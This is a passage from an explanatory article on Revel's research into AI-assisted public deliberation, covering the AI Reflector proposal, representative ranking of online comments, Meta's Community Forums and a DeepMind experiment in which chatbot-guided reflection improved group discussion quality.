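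Revel and Pénigaud judge these tools by two criteria. Under the mirror criterion, a public should be able to recognise itself in the result. Under the reflective criterion, people should have examined their own views in light of other people's. This is their comparison, slightly simplified:

| Method | What people contribute | Framing by organisers | Is it clear how the result came about? | Criteria |
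|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Immediate opinions | Heavy | Yes | Mirror |
| Deliberative poll | Considered opinions | Significant | Yes | Mirror, reflective |
| Polis and Community Notes | Short texts and votes | Light | Yes | Mirror |
| Generative Social Choice | Free text | Mild | Somewhat | Mirror |
| Habermas Machine | Free text and revisions | Mild | Somewhat | Mirror, reflective |
| AI Reflector | Free text after reflection | None | No | Mirror, reflective |

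### The AI Reflector

The AI Reflector in the last row is their own proposal. First, each person writes privately what they think, while a language model prompts them to reflect and may offer facts, counterarguments or other people's experiences. A language model then summarises all the answers, including where people agree, where their views can't be reconciled, and why.

In the block of flats that needs a new boiler, a vote would show that eighteen households want the cheapest quote and twelve don't. An AI Reflector might report that nearly everyone is worried about winter bills, and that the split is between residents who plan to stay and those who expect to move out soon. The residents could then look for an arrangement that suits both groups, such as paying in instalments.

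The main technical difference from the Habermas Machine is that an AI Reflector needn't predict how much each person would like each statement. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a table of scores can capture the reasons and emotions in a debate. They also cite Generative Social Choice, whose participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from the full procedure. But only the full procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee of representation.

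I would also question the "None" under framing, because somebody still chooses the topic and writes the model's instructions. The model's counterarguments can also influence people as much as a pollster's wording can.

 The authors share the second worry and suggest that trained human facilitators help check whether the AI is putting pressure on people.

This may also not count as deliberation at all, since participants never meet and don't have to justify themselves to one another. Revel and Pénigaud reply that an AI Reflector keeps deliberation's minimum requirement, that each contribution be informed, uncoerced and considerate of others. They concede that citizens' assemblies, where randomly selected people deliberate for up to nine months, are better at turning participants into a group that takes responsibility for its proposals. However, only about 8% to 13% of those invited to an assembly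 accept, while an AI Reflector could in principle include everyone. An assembly's organisers also choose the experts and the agenda.

### Why a summary should guide and never bind

Revel and Pénigaud argue that no method can measure the will of the people exactly, because there is no single will to find. Social choice theory provides one reason. Suppose seven voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
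|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, and the votes are the same under each. People's preferences also depend on the options they see and on whether they vote in public or in secret. A summary of preferences is therefore one of several reasonable ones, and the authors compare it to a compass that helps people find a direction without fixing their route.

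A serious objection to this argument is that if voting is also imperfect and depends on the procedure, it could be replaced with an AI system that captures people's views in more detail. Isaac Asimov imagined something similar in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one citizen and then decides who will govern.

The authors give three answers. First, people can consent only to rules they understand. Anyone can follow a count of one vote per person, but nobody can verify that a language model gave every contribution equal attention. Second, a language model can't be held accountable for a decision as an official can, because it will produce plausible reasons for almost anything and has nothing at stake. Third, people who believed the system was wiser than they are would have no standing to challenge it and would stop governing themselves.

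The answer about accountability is the most convincing, because it would still apply if researchers learned to explain exactly how a model reached its summary. Together the three answers make a good case against letting an AI system decide, but a weaker case that its advice is safe. A minister who cites an AI summary to announce that "the public agrees" can gain much of the authority of a vote, and the public can't check the summary any better than it could check a binding decision. Revel and Pénigaud warn that leaders could use the results to justify what they already wanted to do. They call for independent providers and wide access to the technology, but don't propose a rule or institution that would keep advice from becoming binding in practice.

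It was also unclear whether the summaries would be accurate. The Habermas Machine had worked with groups of about five, and Generative Social Choice had handled 100 people by splitting them into batches of at most 20. Researchers had found political bias in how language models answer questions, but the authors didn't know whether it would carry over to summaries. They proposed giving models deliberately lopsided sets of opinions to see whether the summaries overstate or understate the majority.

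The idea has since reached people who run public deliberations. DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), a report from an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, cites the AI Reflector as a use of AI that can strengthen self-reflection. It contrasts this with chatbots that guess a participant's position from demographic data. A later experiment tested whether such a tool helps people reflect.

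## Research at Meta and Google DeepMind

Revel joined Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab in New York in September 2024 as a postdoctoral research scientist. She studied how language models and recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, interact with groups of people.

### Who gets heard in a comment section?

Platforms have room for only a few comments at the top of a news story's comment section, so they score the comments and put the highest-scoring ones there. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), Revel, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied whose views this ranking leaves out. Revel and Milli contributed equally, and their coauthors were Tyler Lu, Jamelle Watson-Daniels and Maximilian Nickel, all at Meta. In June 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published an essay version for general readers.

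Suppose 100 people read a page with room for five comments. Sixty of them like the same five comments, and the other forty like only a sixth comment. If the platform ranks comments by engagement, measured here by likes, the first five comments fill the page and the other forty readers see nothing they agree with.

Other scores can fail too. A bridging rule, which rewards approval from opposing groups, may favour whatever is least divisive. In the paper's example, fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, agree only on posts about Kadeem Allen, who played for both, so a bridging rule could fill the page with posts about him. Earlier researchers found that classifiers that judge civility from the text alone disproportionately flag comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism.

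Revel and her co-authors keep the platform's score but add a constraint called justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues devised in 2017 for electing committees. With $n$ users and $k$ places, a group deserves representation if it has at least $n/k$ members who all approve of some comment in common. At least one of them must then approve of something on display. If $A_u$ is the set of comments that user $u$ approves of and $S$ is the set on display, every group $G$ must satisfy

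$$|G|\ge \frac{n}{k}\ \text{ and }\ \bigcap_{u\in G}A_u\neq\varnothing\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_u\cap S\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for some } u\in G.$$

In the example, $n/k$ is 20, so the forty qualify and the platform must display the sixth comment. The displayed comments then have 280 likes in total instead of 300. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's race, religion or politics, because the groups follow from what people approve of.

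This guarantee is weak because nineteen of the 100 readers could share a favourite comment and still see nothing they like. The constraint also doesn't take a comment's content into account. If twenty readers approve of one insulting comment and nothing else, the platform has to show it, however low its civility score.

### What representation costs a platform

The paper defines the price of justified representation as the best score without the constraint divided by the best score with it. In the example, the price is 300/280, or about 1.07. The price has no upper limit for scores that ignore what users approve of. For bridging scores it can be as high as $k$, so the constraint could reduce the score of a page of ten comments by nine tenths.

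The price is much lower when users fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members like. With $\gamma$ such groups, the platform can reserve one place for each group's comment and fill the other $k-\gamma$ places with its highest-scoring comments. Those comments carry at least a share $(k-\gamma)/k$ of the original total, so the price is at most

$$\frac{k}{k-\gamma}.$$

With eight places and two groups, the platform keeps at least three quarters of its score. The paper also proves a similar bound for groups whose members tend to agree but don't always.

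They then tested the constraint on comments about campus protests, which a representative sample of Americans had written in the summer of 2024. The comments came from two sessions, with about 300 participants each, on Remesh, a website where people answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. For each of ten questions, the team picked eight comments under three scores. The third score came from Perspective API, a set of Google classifiers that rate a comment's text for qualities such as respect, nuance and reasoning.

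| Score | Users with no comment they approve of | The same, with the constraint | Questions where the score alone met the constraint | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 50% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 4% | 2% | 100% | 1.18 |

The prices come from a fast approximate method, because finding the best set exactly can take too long on a large platform. The method adds comments until every group that deserves representation has it, then fills the remaining places by score. The 1.18 overstates the price for the Perspective ranking, which is really 1 because the ranking already met the constraint on all ten questions. A platform that checked for this first would not have needed to change the ranking.

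Surprisingly, a score based only on the text represented people best. Revel and colleagues suggest that respect and nuance may appeal to many groups, but they also point to a possible flaw in the data. Participants voted on only a small share of the comments, and Remesh's software predicted their other votes. The software may predict more agreement with longer comments, which also tend to score higher on Perspective.

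The results are a good reason to try the constraint on a real platform. The researchers only re-ranked old comments, so they couldn't see how readers would react. A platform would also have to decide whose approval counts and infer that approval from likes, which people sometimes give for reasons other than agreement.

### When every answer sounds alike

At Meta, Revel and fourteen others wrote *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025). The paper studies a problem developers face when they ask people to compare a chatbot's answers, which is that people can't choose an answer nobody offers them. Ranking comments has a similar limit, because a ranking can only include comments that somebody has written.

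They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The answers were written to reflect either traditional or secular values, or to favour either security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team also gave the requests to 21 language models, whose answers in English leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

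Sampling more answers from the same model didn't help much, since a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. When the team instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", 60% of sets included one. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from which a reward model can at least learn that people disagree about such values.

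### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has also consulted the public through Community Forums, which it began in 2022 and runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Democracy Technologies, a news site, called the collaboration the first deliberative poll a private company had initiated to learn what people think about its products.

According to Meta, the company and the lab recruit a representative sample in each country and help participants with internet access and childcare if needed. As in any deliberative poll, participants answer a survey at the start and again at the end. In between, they study background material, discuss the issue in groups of eight to ten, and question a panel of experts. The groups meet on Stanford's online platform, where software manages the speaking turns. Stanford publishes the results.

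Meta held its first forum on generative AI in October 2023, before Revel joined the company, and its second a year later. An industry-wide forum on AI agents followed in November 2025, with 503 participants in India and the United States. The first two compare as follows:

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
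| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should interact with users and personalise their help |

Some accounts give higher numbers. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) explains that the platform counts everyone who joined a discussion room, while results reports usually count only people who completed both surveys. In 2024 another 1,033 people answered the surveys without deliberating, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). This control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway.

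In 2023, most participants accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users are told. In 2024, participants again supported memory, especially when it came with transparency and user controls, and favoured agents that respond to emotional cues.

An obvious criticism of the forum is that participants have no power over the outcome. Meta doesn't promise to follow the results, and these results suit a company that wants to build such products. Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the forum was meant to complement advice from experts and other stakeholders. Meta responded after the 2024 forum by promising to publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford planned calls to tell past participants what had happened. Disclosure makes it easier to see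 when Meta ignores a result, though Meta still makes the decision. Meta also says that its forum on the metaverse played a direct role in a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds.

When it announced the 2024 results, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also reported that a team of Meta AI experts had begun research with it on using AI to scale up deliberation. One aim was to improve the sessions with experts, where there is time for only a few of the participants' questions. In *Question the Questions*, a paper from Meta, Stanford and other universities, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) used justified representation to examine how moderators choose these questions. The researchers estimated how well a question suited each participant by how close it was in meaning to the one that participant had proposed.

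The questions moderators chose failed the test in six of twelve past sessions. In one session of the 2023 forum, a single unasked question would have served about 60 of the 293 participants better than any question that was asked. Questions written by a language model usually did better. The estimates depend on software that measures similarity of meaning, and the team couldn't ask the original participants whether they agreed.

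This paper and Revel's public profiles do not connect her with the Community Forums, and her name is not in the author lists of the reports on the 2023 and 2024 forums.

### The move to Google DeepMind

Revel was at Google DeepMind by October 2026, when a paper by Li and colleagues listed her there as co-senior author with Nick Dufour. Neither the paper nor her public profiles give her job title or say when she moved. The Knight Institute's profile still describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at Meta, as does a February 2026 version of the Community Alignment paper. That version doesn't show when she moved, because researchers often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work.

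The October 2026 paper tests private reflection, the first half of the AI Reflector that Revel had proposed with Pénigaud, and leaves out the summary.

Scholars disagree about whether private reflection is good for a discussion. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads, by imagining how others see the matter. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe. A chatbot that asks questions might provide some of the opposition they lack.

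### Seven minutes with a chatbot

The team recruited 1,465 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 1,173 of them completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

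Participants first read a neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **AI-guided reflection (128 groups):** a conversation with a chatbot about the policy.
- **Written reflection (132 groups):** writing about their view, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason.
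- **No reflection (131 groups):** watching an unrelated video.

After a survey, they discussed the policy for ten minutes by text chat, with no AI present, and then answered a final survey.

The chatbot used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It was instructed to write only two or three sentences at a time and not to praise, criticise or try to change anyone's view. In one conversation, a supporter of the Medicaid rule admitted having no idea how it would work in practice. The chatbot asked how the rule fitted with the participant's remark about the importance of health, since people may need to be healthy before they can work. The participant called the problem "somewhat circular" and later told the group that the rule might be unfair to people with health problems.

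### How the team measured a good discussion

The main measure was the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for political debates that Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. The DeepMind version scores each message on seven features: engagement with others, level of justification, content of justification, respect for the groups affected, respect for other people's proposals, respect for counterarguments, and efforts to find agreement. For level of justification, a bare opinion gets 0, a reason without a clear link to the conclusion gets 1, a complete argument gets 2, and two complete arguments get 3.

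Gemma also did the scoring. It set aside off-topic messages and scored the rest three times, and the team combined the three results. If $M_g$ is the set of relevant messages in group $g$, and $s_{mj}$ is the score of message $m$ on feature $j$, the group's quality is

$$D_g=\frac{1}{|M_g|}\sum_{m\in M_g}\sum_{j=1}^{7}s_{mj}.$$

The table gives differences between conditions as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

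| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 groups with opposing views | 88 groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-guided vs no reflection | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI-guided vs written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written vs no reflection | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median group that hadn't reflected. Written reflection on the same questions made no detectable difference, which suggests that the back-and-forth with the chatbot matters. But the chatbot groups also looked up outside information more often, as the chatbot suggested when they asked it for facts, so some of the gain may come from being better informed.

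The advantage over no reflection holds under the team's other ways of calculating the score. But the advantage over written reflection falls to 0.23 and narrowly misses statistical significance when every group member counts equally, regardless of how many messages they sent.

The gain was concentrated in groups that disagreed, where better discussion is most useful. However, only 88 groups were like-minded, and their margin of error is too wide to rule out an equally large gain from the chatbot.

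### Most changes in attitude faded

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for opponents ($d=0.15$) and a better understanding of their reasons ($d=0.17$) than those who had written alone. Written reflection made people less confident that they understood the policy, and their positions were more extreme than those of people who had watched the video. Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict the more extreme positions.

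After the discussion, most of these differences were no longer significant. Chatbot users still felt more empathy and felt better prepared than the writers, but their attitudes did not differ significantly on any measure from those of people who had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the discussion gave the other participants the benefits that chatbot users had already gained.

The changes in opinion fit this explanation. During the seven minutes, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of writers and 17% of video watchers. Over the whole study, people in all three conditions moved by about three quarters of a point, and in the same direction on average. This is some evidence that the chatbot didn't push people towards one side, at least on these three policies.

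### How far to trust the result

The most serious concern is that Gemma was both the chatbot and the judge. If participants picked up the chatbot's way of arguing, the judge might give them higher scores for it. The judge was given only the discussion and not the group's condition, but that wouldn't remove such a bias.

To check Gemma's scores, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all the messages again. Its group scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.88, though Gemini is also a Google model and may share some of the same biases. The team also had three people score each of 108 messages. On the 89 messages that both the raters and Gemma judged relevant, their total scores correlated at 0.70. Agreement on individual features ranged from 0.74 for level of justification to 0.05 for respect for groups.

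These checks show that the index measures something people also recognise. They don't establish whether people would see the same gain, because the average gain over no reflection was only 0.23 points on the index and the human sample covered about 1% of all messages. Having people score complete discussions from each condition would be a better test.

Everyone in a group also had the same preparation, so the experiment can't show whether one prepared person improves a discussion with two unprepared people. This matters for public websites, where most people would probably skip a seven-minute conversation before commenting. The authors suggest that sites such as Reddit could try a 30-second prompt before people post, but they haven't tested one, and it would be far shorter than the exercise that worked in the experiment.
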